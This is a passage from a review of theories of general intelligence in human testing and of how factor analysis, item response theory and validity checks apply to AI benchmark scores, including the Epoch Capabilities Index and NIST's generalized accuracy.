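Spearman's followers calculated huge numbers of these comparisons, since a battery of 20 tests allows 14,535 of them. They also tended to remove tests that broke the pattern. Thomson observes that this proves only that one can assemble a battery with a single common factor. Many batteries do not have one. Even a perfect fit shows only that the scores look as if they had one common cause.

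### Sampling many small elements

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, reproduced Spearman's pattern with dice. Thomson and some students threw 145 dice for each of 36 imaginary boys. Each boy took ten "tests", and his score on a test was the sum of certain dice. Some dice counted towards several tests, but none counted towards more than five, so there was no general factor. The scores still met Spearman's criterion for one. Thomson had arranged the overlaps to get this result, and he concluded only that Spearman's calculations could not establish general ability, not that it was a fiction.

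In later versions of the model, the overlaps arise by chance. Suppose the mind contains 10,000 small elements, which Thomson called bonds. A bond might be an inherited trait, a piece of knowledge or a habit of thought, and a person's strength in one is unrelated to their strength in another. The number-series test draws on a random 64% of the bonds, the vocabulary test on a random 49% and the rotation test on a random 36%.

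The first two tests use 6,400 and 4,900 bonds, and by chance they should have 0.64 × 0.49 × 10,000 = 3,136 in common. Their correlation is the number they share divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

3,136 / √(6,400 × 4,900) = 3,136 / 5,600 = 0.56

The same calculation gives a correlation of 0.48 between number series and rotation and 0.42 between vocabulary and rotation. The one-factor model implied the same correlations, but here no general ability produces them.

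The shares are the squares of the earlier loadings, so the sum of all 10,000 of a person's bonds correlates with the three tests at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The sampling model therefore contains a quantity that behaves like g, but it is the sum of many unrelated things.

Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, concludes from this that Thomson merely cut general ability into pieces and renamed them, reasoning that if any bond can help with any test, each bond is already a bit of general ability. The algebra is the same for both models, and *Measuring mental capacity* describes them as statistically indistinguishable, but they imply different causes. Strengthening one bond would help only with the tests that use it, whereas strengthening a single general ability would help with all three. Tredoux also complains, fairly, that Thomson never explained how the mind would organise thousands of bonds to solve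 a problem.

### Abilities that help one another grow

van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), proposed a different explanation, called mutualism. They compare the mind to a lake. Ecologists who survey several lakes might find that those with cleaner water also have more fish and a greater variety of plants. There need not be a single "lake factor" behind this, because water quality, plants and fish may support one another. In the same way, a child with a better memory can learn better strategies, and better strategies make memory more efficient.

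The model borrows an equation from population biology:

dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ M_ij x_j x_i / K_i

Here x_i is the level of ability i, a_i is its rate of growth, K_i is the limit it would reach on its own, and M_ij is how much ability j helps ability i. The sum covers all the other abilities. Growth stops when x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij x_j, so each ability ends up above K_i by an amount that depends on the levels of the others.

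Suppose there are only two abilities, vocabulary and reasoning, and each M is 0.5. A child whose limits are 4 for vocabulary and 2 for reasoning ends up at about 6.7 for vocabulary and 5.3 for reasoning. A child with limits of 6 and 2 ends up at about 9.3 and 6.7. Both children have the same limit for reasoning, but the second reasons better because of a larger vocabulary. If the two limits are independent and have the same variance across many children, the final levels correlate at 0.8.

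Much weaker help is enough when there are more abilities. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities, independent limits and every M set to 0.05. The abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted them well. This version of mutualism and a one-factor model with equal loadings imply exactly the same correlations. But the simulated people did not differ in any general ability. One person could do well because of high limits for memory and another because of high limits for language.

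### Tests that share executive processes

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory is closer to Thomson's, but they identify the shared elements more specifically, as mostly executive processes such as keeping a goal in mind and controlling attention. Psychologists have studied these processes through working memory, the ability to hold information while using it. Nearly all tests require some executive processes, while a vocabulary test also requires verbal processes and a rotation test also requires spatial ones. That would explain why all tests correlate and why tests with similar content correlate more strongly.

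In the theory's item response model, strength in one kind of process cannot fully make up for weakness in another. Suppose a pupil's verbal processes are good enough for 90% of the questions on a verbal test and her executive processes for only half. If the two are independent, she answers 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% correctly. The same executive weakness would also lower her marks on number and rotation tests.

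On this theory, people have no general ability that g measures. Kovacs and Conway (2019) describe IQ as an index of specific abilities, the same type of summary as socioeconomic status. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) compare such a summary to an economic index.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The explanations can produce the same correlations among scores collected at one time, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart, such as the effects of training or injury and the way abilities change with age.

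| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| A single general ability | Anything that changes this ability changes all scores, in proportion to their loadings |
| Sampling | Changing one element affects only the tests that use it |
| Mutualism | A gain in one ability leads to later gains in others |
| Process overlap | Executive damage lowers most scores, while damage to verbal or spatial processes lowers scores mainly in that area |

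Brain injuries can damage verbal abilities and spare spatial ones, or the reverse. Kovacs and Conway consider this strong evidence against a single general ability. If someone used the same ability for vocabulary and for rotating shapes, they argue, an injury could not ruin performance on only one of them. A supporter of g can reply that the injury damaged an ability specific to one test, which the one-factor model allows for. This reply is consistent, but it becomes less plausible as researchers find more separate impairments.

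Some supporters of g think of it as a property of the whole brain, such as the speed of mental operations, that affects every ability, rather than as an ability itself. Injuries with specific effects don't count against this version, but its supporters need to identify the property. Kovacs and Conway think the integrity of the brain's white matter, the fibres that connect its regions, is a promising candidate, though it explains only about 10% of the variance in g.

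Specific impairments are also hard to explain with Thomson's original model, in which every test draws at random on the whole mind. Critics of sampling add that some very narrow tests load highly on g, and that repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly, though the tasks seem similar. Van der Maas and colleagues (2017) question how robust these findings are.

The most direct test of mutualism followed people over time. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* analysed data on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People who started with higher vocabulary scores gained more in reasoning, and vice versa. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a g model or one based on investment theory, in which reasoning helps people acquire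 knowledge but not the reverse. But the study was observational, so something else, such as good schooling, might have contributed to both gains.

If abilities start out unrelated and come to correlate by helping one another, as mutualism proposes, g should grow stronger during childhood. *Dynamic Mutualism Versus g Factor Theory* (2013) tested this in 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. The strength of g rose only slightly up to about age 10, and much or all of the rise may have come from differences in the number of tests each age group took. Supporters of mutualism dispute that the theory requires a large rise after early childhood. They can also point to a 1949 study by Nancy Bayley that found almost no correlation between test scores in the first three years of life and scores at 18. Mutualism predicts this because, in the theory, a person's starting levels don't affect the final ones, but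 tests for infants may instead measure different things from later tests.

These results do not all favour the same explanation, and more than one may be right. In 2017, van der Maas and colleagues combined several explanations in a model where abilities help one another grow, tests draw on several abilities at once, and working memory has more influence than most other abilities. The model is plausible, but having so many parts makes it harder to refute.

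### Thurstone's profile of abilities

Spearman's single factor soon proved too simple. Vocabulary and reading comprehension scores correlate more strongly with each other than with scores for rotating shapes or finding a route, which cannot happen if g is all they share. In 1938 the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone instead proposed a set of "primary mental abilities", usually listed as verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, space, memory, perceptual speed and reasoning.

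The choice between a vector and a number also arises in human testing. Thurstone would describe Nadia with a list of seven values, and Spearman with a single value of g. Both descriptions are inferred from her answers, so Thurstone's list resembles the vector of intelligence that the NIST white paper proposed, rather than a vector of performance.

Thurstone at first treated the abilities as uncorrelated, but they turned out to correlate, so psychologists reintroduced g at a higher level. In the hierarchical models that many psychologists now use, tests correlate because they share abilities such as verbal or spatial ability, and these abilities correlate because of g. But a model that leaves out g and only records how the abilities correlate usually fits just as well. Kovacs and Conway add that an analyst can always extract a general factor when all the correlations are positive. Extracting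 one therefore adds no evidence for a general ability beyond the positive correlations themselves.

The correlations limit how much a single number can convey. If g accounts for half of the variation in a set of tests, anyone who reports only g leaves out the other half, part of which is measurement error. Kovacs and Conway report, for example, that women on average do better on most verbal tests and men on three-dimensional spatial ones. A profile of separate scores shows such differences, but each score rests on fewer questions and is therefore less reliable. A general score is a reasonable summary when the purpose is broad, such as deciding which pupils may need extra help.

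### Rising scores and measurement invariance

Average scores on intelligence tests rose a great deal during the twentieth century. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn. Kovacs and Conway cite gains of up to 15 IQ points per generation on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete patterns of shapes. Scores on vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose only 2 or 3 points in half a century.

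A rise in g alone would not produce such unequal gains. If Raven's has a g loading of 0.8 and vocabulary has one of 0.7, a 15-point gain on Raven's (one standard deviation) would require g to rise by 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 standard deviations. Vocabulary scores would then rise by 0.7 × 1.25 = 0.875 standard deviations, or about 13 points, which is more than they actually rose.

More specific abilities might have risen instead, or the tests might have become easier for reasons unrelated to ability. To investigate this, researchers test for measurement invariance, the condition that a test relates to the construct in the same way in every group. They describe scores in each generation by

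x = τ + λη + e

where η is the latent ability, λ is the loading, e is everything specific to the test, including error, and τ, the intercept, is the score expected of someone whose η is zero. Suppose τ is 50 for people tested in 1970 and 55 for people tested in 2000, while λ is the same. Two people with equal ability, one from each generation, will then differ by five points on average. If average ability did not change, the later generation still scores five points higher. Researchers fit the model to both generations together, force the loadings and intercepts to be equal, and let only the latent abilities differ. If the model then fits much worse, changes in those abilities cannot explain all of the gains.

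In *Are Intelligence Tests Measurement Invariant Over Time?* (2004), Jelte Wicherts and colleagues tested for measurement invariance across generations in five datasets from the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia, and found that it failed in all five. They concluded that the gains were not simply increases in the abilities that the tests were meant to measure. Some of those abilities may still have risen. The analysis does not identify what else changed, but people may have become more familiar with such tests. Because the same score can mean different things in different generations, an average gain of 15 points is not evidence that people became 15 points more intelligent.

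The same condition applies to any comparison between groups, such as people who speak different languages. A strong general factor within each group is not enough to meet it, because two groups can have identical loadings but different intercepts.

### What g predicts at school and work

General scores predict many outcomes outside testing, including income, health and how long people live. They also predict school grades. In *Intelligence and School Grades* (2015), Roth and colleagues combined 240 samples totalling more than 100,000 pupils. They estimated a correlation of 0.54 between test scores and grades, after correcting for measurement error and for samples that covered only part of the range of ability. Squaring the correlation shows that scores and grades share about 29% of their variation.

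Estimates of the correlation between cognitive test scores and job performance have fallen. Psychologists long cited a figure of 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Part of that figure came from a correction for range restriction. Employers see only the performance of people they hired, who tend to have similar scores, and this lowers the observed correlation. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviews had corrected too much for this, and lowered the estimate to 0.31. In *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2024), Sackett and colleagues used 113 studies from this century and found a correlation of 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after.

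None of this shows that g is a single ability. A sum of Thomson's bonds or an index of abilities that help one another grow would also predict grades, because schoolwork draws on many of the same skills as the tests. The predictions are more useful for deciding how to use the scores. Spearman hoped that researchers would measure how much general intelligence matters for each post, instead of arguing over whether marks in Greek syntax show a capacity to command troops. By the latest estimate, general scores share only about 5% of their variation with job performance, so an employer who relies on them alone will often choose the wrong person.

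## What correlations among AI benchmark scores show

Language models' benchmark scores also show a positive manifold. A model that scores higher than others on school mathematics usually also scores higher on writing code and answering science questions. Since 2023, researchers have analysed these scores much as Spearman analysed exam ranks, with models as the test takers and benchmarks as the tests.

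### Early factor studies

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes two early studies. In one, from 2023, Burnell and colleagues analysed the results of 29 models on 34 language tasks. They extracted three factors, which they named language modelling, reasoning and comprehension, but the sample was small and the three-factor model fitted poorly by the usual standards. The comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's parameter count, which is the number of values that training adjusts and a common measure of model size.

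In 2024, Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 AI models on a public leaderboard and kept 591 after removing redundant ones. They tried to match the benchmarks to separate human abilities, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. The statistical model that did fit had a general factor with an average loading of 0.81, which accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores. They still concluded that such scores justify describing AI models in terms of achievement rather than intelligence, as Krakauer (2026) explains in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

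### A general factor in 39 models

Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to models released in late 2025. More than half of the table is empty, because the newer benchmarks did not exist when the early models came out and developers no longer report scores on the older ones. Eight benchmarks had enough models in common to compare. All 28 pairwise correlations among them were positive, ranging from 0.42 to 0.96 with an average of 0.82.

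Nineteen models had scores on all five of Krakauer's core benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions). Krakauer applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum, the first component, captured 90% of the variation. Krakauer calls it G and compares its 90% with the 40–60% that g typically captures in human tests.

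The two figures are not quite comparable. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share is

(1 + (K − 1) r) / K

If five tests correlate at only 0.5, the first principal component still accounts for 60% of the variance, and with five unrelated tests it accounts for 20%. Principal component analysis also has no separate term for variation specific to one test, such as a quirk of its answer format, so some of it can end up in the component. Still, the correlations between benchmark scores across models are unusually high.

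### Models as test takers

Psychologists usually test people who have developed separately, but language models are products that companies build to outdo earlier ones. Improvement from one generation of models to the next can by itself produce a general factor. Suppose two benchmarks are uncorrelated among models released in the same year, and scores on each have a standard deviation of 10 points. Models from the first year average 30 on both, and models from the next year average 70 on both. If an analyst pools equal numbers of models from the two years, the benchmarks correlate at 0.8, because 400 of the 500 units of variance on each come from the difference between years.

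Krakauer gives other reasons why models are not independent subjects. Developers train them on overlapping internet text and tune them for well-known benchmarks, and the people who design new benchmarks know what current models can do. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests. A general factor could therefore come from shared training material, from the money spent on each model, or from an ability that training produces, and the correlations look the same in each case.

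To remove the effect of time, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and analysed how far each model was above or below the line. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. All ten correlations among the remaining differences were positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Steady progress over time therefore does not fully explain the correlations. However, this method does not adjust for model size or cost, which can differ widely even between models released in the same month.

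### Whether the factor has weakened

Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis within each, leaving out GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

In Krakauer's interpretation, G was strongest while every laboratory took the same approach of training bigger models on more text, and it weakened once they began to specialise in step-by-step reasoning, code and tool use.

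The samples are too small to establish this. Krakauer shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times to see how large a component could arise by chance. The first component passed this test in every set of models large enough to test, but a second one never did. The last period had only four models, too few to test. A ceiling effect may also have contributed to the decline. Between the second and third periods, the average score on the five core benchmarks rose from 59% to 80%. When scores bunch near the top, correlations fall for the same reason that they fall among employees a company has already selected for ability.

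Krakauer also reports that seven of the ten correlations among the benchmarks become negative once G is removed, and interprets this as a trade-off in which models gain in one skill at the expense of another. But the method makes negative correlations almost inevitable. All five benchmarks have nearly the same weight in G, so after it is removed, what remains of each model's five scores must add up to about zero. Five quantities that add up to zero and vary equally have an average correlation of exactly −0.25, and Krakauer's average is −0.24.

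G also "rotated" by 6.4 degrees when the model DeepSeek V3 joined the sample, meaning that the benchmarks' weights changed. The change was small, since the old and new weights have a cosine similarity of 0.994, where 1 would mean identical proportions. A better-supported conclusion is that one component describes these models well, and that there is not yet enough data to tell whether its strength is changing.

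### Size as a cause of the scores

Kearns studied the effect of model size in a much larger sample of 4,395 openly available models. Each had scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles that includes detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. In a standard factor model of the scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Parameter count explained 47% of the differences between models on this factor, and Kearns concluded that the factor was a proxy for size.

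Kearns then built what the thesis calls a structured capabilities model, in which size affects capabilities and capabilities affect scores:

capability = w × log(parameters) + remainder
score = sum of (loading × capability) + error

The remainder accounts for differences in capability between models of the same size, and the error accounts for distortions in scores from causes such as confusing instructions. Kearns also transformed the scores, because accuracy rises with model size along an S-shaped curve, not a straight line. The analysis found three large factors, which account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation, and two small ones. The first factor is strongest in simple tasks such as counting objects, the second in tasks such as spotting sarcasm, and the third in tasks that require a model to keep track of changes over several steps. The second factor starts to rise at a larger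 model size than the first, and the third at a larger size still.

Kearns takes this as evidence that the general factor was illusory. But an analysis of the transformed scores without size produced almost the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%, so the transformation broke up the dominant factor, not the inclusion of size. In a separate analysis, Kearns subtracted the effect of parameter count from every score, and the average correlation among the tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Size explains part of the positive manifold, but much of it remains. Parameter count leaves out how much text a model was trained on, so the full effect of scale may be larger.

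The evidence that the new model is better is mixed. Including size improved two standard criteria that balance fit against complexity, but worsened the other measures of fit. Kearns also hid each task in turn and used the capabilities estimated from the other 18 to predict the highest scores on it. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method based on principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task.

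The structured capabilities model is still a more sensible starting point than a model borrowed unchanged from human testing, because it explicitly includes the effect of an AI system's size, a known design choice, on every capability. An analyst who leaves this out may mistake the effect of size for intelligence.

### Ability and the difficulty of the questions

Factor studies start from each model's average score on a benchmark, and that score depends on the questions as well as on the model. The Rasch model, in which the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty, shows how much the choice of questions can matter.

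Suppose a language model has an ability of 1. On an easy question, with a difficulty of 0, its chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 0.73. On a hard question, with a difficulty of 2, it is 1 / (1 + e^1), or 0.27. A benchmark with equal numbers of easy and hard questions gives it an expected accuracy of 50%. If nine tenths of the questions are easy, the expected accuracy is

0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.68

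The score has risen by 18 points, although the model is the same. A second model with an ability of 1.5 would get about 60% on the balanced benchmark. Comparing that score with the first model's 68% on the easier benchmark would rank the two models in the wrong order.

Multiple-choice questions require an adjustment for guessing. Kearns uses a three-parameter version:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − β)))

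As before, θ is ability and β is difficulty. c is the chance of guessing correctly, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker models. With four options, c is 0.25. If a is 1, guessing alone raises the first model's chance of answering a hard question correctly from 27% to 45%.

Correcting for difficulty requires estimating it first, usually by giving every question to many models. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) describes a method that requires less testing, in which a separate program learns to predict a question's difficulty from its wording. This also makes adaptive testing easier, because a tester can choose or even generate questions close to a model's estimated ability, which are the most informative. However, any errors in the predicted difficulties will carry over into the estimated abilities.

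When a model works as an agent, the estimated θ partly reflects its harness, as the Stanford AIMS Lab points out. The same is true of scores on ARC-AGI-3.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In February 2026, NIST published a report on the statistics of benchmarks, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. The report distinguishes two quantities that people often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions of that kind that the benchmark could have included.

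Two imaginary models that both get 80 of 100 questions right show the difference between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. The first always gets the same 80 right, so its benchmark accuracy is 80% with no uncertainty. But a new set of 100 questions might include more of the sort it fails, so as an estimate of generalized accuracy, the 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. The second model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly. A single run also has a standard error of 4 points, but this comes from luck in answering. Ten runs would reduce the second model's standard error to about 1.3 points for both kinds of accuracy, but the first model's would stay at 4 points for generalized accuracy.

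Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each language model's latent capability and treat question difficulties as random draws from a wider population. They tested the approach on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, explains that the mixed models' estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to simple averages but had narrower margins of error. It also warns that two language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A leaderboard can then rank the two correctly on its own questions but give little reason to expect the same order on other questions.

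The two sources of variation in the example above can also be told apart in the models' results. A set of the language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about tables of data and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, they tended to get the same questions right or wrong each time, like the first imaginary model. On the logic problems, they were less consistent when they repeated a question. A better estimate for the first task therefore requires more questions, while repeated runs help more for the second.

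Keller and colleagues estimated the difficulty of GPQA Diamond questions from models' answers and found that these estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. Chemistry questions were particularly hard for the models. Either people and models find different questions hard, or the labels are also an unreliable guide to what people find hard.

Generalized accuracy assumes that the questions represent a wider population. BIG-Bench Hard may not meet this assumption, because its tasks were selected as ones on which no language model had beaten the average human rater. Its questions therefore represent problems that were hard for the models of that time, rather than reasoning problems in general. The narrower margins of error do not account for this kind of selection.

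### How the Epoch Capabilities Index merges benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Epoch AI compares it to chess, where players have ratings and so do puzzles. Each language model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score is

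score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. An earlier version of this approach, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), assumed that scores rise in a straight line with capability until they reach 100%.

The index connects benchmarks through models with scores on more than one of them. Suppose model P scores 80% on an old benchmark and 30% on a new one, and both slopes are 1. The formula puts P's capability 1.39 above the old benchmark's difficulty and 0.85 below the new one's, so the new benchmark is harder by about 2.23. Model Q has a score only on the new benchmark, 60%, which puts it 0.41 above the new benchmark's difficulty. Q is therefore 2.64 above the old benchmark's difficulty and should score about 93% on it. The index can use such links to compare models released years apart, even though the old benchmark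 is now too easy to distinguish new models and the new one was too hard for old models.

Epoch AI's *Overview* reports 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together, from the scores alone, and publishes a 90% interval for each capability. It excludes models with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, since scores near 0% or 100% give little information about how far a model's capability is above or below a benchmark's difficulty.

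Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 and said the previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. A model's score can change because Epoch AI refits the index as new results arrive. Later that month, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) named the two models in its title as the top of the index, though neither met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

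The formula gives each model one capability value for all 41 benchmarks, so it leaves out differences between fields that appear in Lee's separate indexes for mathematics and software. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The general ranking would mislead a company that wants a programming assistant. Because the benchmarks are strongly correlated, the single number is a fair summary across many models, but it may not put two close rivals in the right order for a particular task.

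### Scales without a zero or a unit

Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the differences between them, so the expected scores stay the same. Multiplying every capability and difficulty by 5 and dividing every slope by 5 also leaves the expected scores unchanged. The scores therefore cannot determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Epoch AI sets both by convention, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

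Suppose it had set them at 0 and 100 instead. Claude Fable 5.2 would then have 220 instead of 174.

| Model | Published scale | Alternative scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 220 |

Fable 5.2's ECI is 1.16 times GPT-5's on the published scale and 2.2 times GPT-5's on the alternative scale, although both scales predict exactly the same scores. Calling one model 16% more capable than another because of its ECI is therefore meaningless. Celsius temperatures have the same limitation, since 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. Physicists can calculate meaningful ratios by measuring temperature from absolute zero, but nobody has found an equivalent zero for capability.

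Differences are a little more robust. On both scales, Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-5 is 1.2 times GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But this ratio depends on the formula. An analyst could replace each capability C with e^(C/20), do the same to the difficulties and rewrite the formula to match. The predictions would stay the same, but the first lead would be about 3.7 times the second. Michell's objection about equal steps applies here too.

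The effect of a ten-point rise in ECI also varies by benchmark. Epoch AI compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08 respectively. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. Epoch AI describes an ECI value as an abstract number and provides a chart that converts it into an expected score on each benchmark. These expected scores are easier to interpret than the index, and researchers can test them against actual scores, which they cannot do with ratios of ECI values.

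### Convergent and discriminant validity

Benchmarks are usually named after what they are supposed to measure, such as reasoning or bias. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed using correlations to check whether a test measures what it is supposed to. Tests of the same construct should correlate strongly (convergent validity), and tests of different constructs should correlate less strongly (discriminant validity). They also recommended measuring each construct by several methods. If a class takes written and oral tests in both algebra and French, the written algebra marks should agree better with the oral algebra marks than with the written French marks. Otherwise the written tests may mostly measure how well pupils write.

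Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this approach to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They sorted 17 of the benchmarks under four capability labels (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization) and the other 39 under seven safety labels, such as bias, refusal and privacy. They excluded eight benchmarks, either because the best models scored about the same as the typical one or because scores depended on the answer format. They then compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models.

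Among benchmarks that shared a safety label (bias, refusal or safety detection), many correlations between scores were close to zero and some were negative. A company choosing a model for its low bias could therefore pick a different one depending on which bias benchmark it used. The benchmarks are not necessarily badly made, because "bias" may cover several unrelated things and each benchmark might measure one of them well. But a reader could not tell from the label which one it measured.

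Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Those with the same label agreed, but reasoning benchmarks ranked the models about as similarly to knowledge benchmarks as to one another. Only summarization produced a distinct ranking. Desai and colleagues confirmed this using answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one Rasch-type model with a shared ability and another with a separate ability for each benchmark, then predicted answers they had held back. They scored the predictions by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfectly sorting right answers from wrong ones. Separate abilities raised AUC by only 0.011 on average for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark. The gain was 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks, so separate abilities helped no more for pairs with different labels than for pairs with the same label.

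A general factor could cause this, whether it reflects scale or something else. Desai and colleagues did not remove it before comparing the labels, and they suggest that others do so, which might reveal differences between reasoning and knowledge. But human tests have a general factor too, and even without removing it, vocabulary correlates more with reading comprehension than with rotating shapes. By that standard, these benchmarks give little support to separate scores for "reasoning" and "knowledge".

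Krakauer's results also give a reason to distrust benchmarks' subject labels. GSM8K and MATH are both mathematics benchmarks, but after the adjustment for release date, GSM8K correlated most strongly with the programming benchmark HumanEval, at 0.90. MATH correlated at 0.86 with the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. Difficulty may explain these pairs better than subject does. GSM8K and HumanEval are the easier benchmarks, and tests of similar difficulty tend to separate the same models.

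One pair of safety labels did work as intended. Refusal benchmarks reward a model for declining harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks reward it for answering harmless requests that sound harmful. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first and fail the second. The two kinds of benchmark ranked models in nearly opposite orders, and treating them as separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.062, more than for any other pair of labels.

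Agreement between two benchmarks often depended more on how they were scored than on their labels. Desai and colleagues analysed reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks in three formats: multiple choice, free answers that must match a key, and free answers graded by another language model. Sharing a format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a label. When the researchers distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, sharing a label no longer predicted greater agreement. In a separate comparison of bias benchmarks, the race and gender versions of one benchmark agreed better than two different benchmarks of gender bias did. Campbell and Fiske designed their method to detect this pattern.

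BBQ, a widely used benchmark for social bias, seems to measure reasoning more than bias. One of its questions mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Burnell and colleagues found that BBQ belonged with their reasoning factor, and Desai and colleagues later found that its accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Developers of recent commercial models often report this score as their only measure of bias. It could rise because a new model reasons better, even if the model is as biased as its predecessor.

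## Tests designed around named abilities

A benchmark's name is often a poor guide to what it measures, as BBQ shows. Some researchers therefore start from a list of abilities, and either build tests for each ability or rate existing questions by how much of each ability they require. A system then receives a value for every ability, which makes these the current methods most similar to the vector of intelligence (VI) from the NIST workshops. They still infer the values from the system's answers, without examining its internals.

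### Ten domains from a theory of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from about a century of factor analyses of human test scores. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as visual processing, and divides those into narrow abilities, such as quickly finding a path through a maze.

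Each of ten broad abilities is worth ten points out of 100, divided among the narrow abilities within it. For on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth four points, deduction two, theory of mind (working out what other people believe) two, and planning and adaptation one each. Adaptation means discovering an unstated rule from feedback, as in a card-sorting test where the test-taker hears only whether each choice was right. OpenAI's GPT-5 received full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction and nothing for adaptation, for a total of seven out of ten.

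| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

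Hendrycks and colleagues don't set fixed questions. They describe the tasks, give examples, and leave people to grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. They usually treat success on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient, since a developer may have trained the model on similar material, and they advise graders to rephrase questions to check for this. This flexibility means that two graders can give the same model different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, but their published totals have no margin of error to show how large the differences might be.

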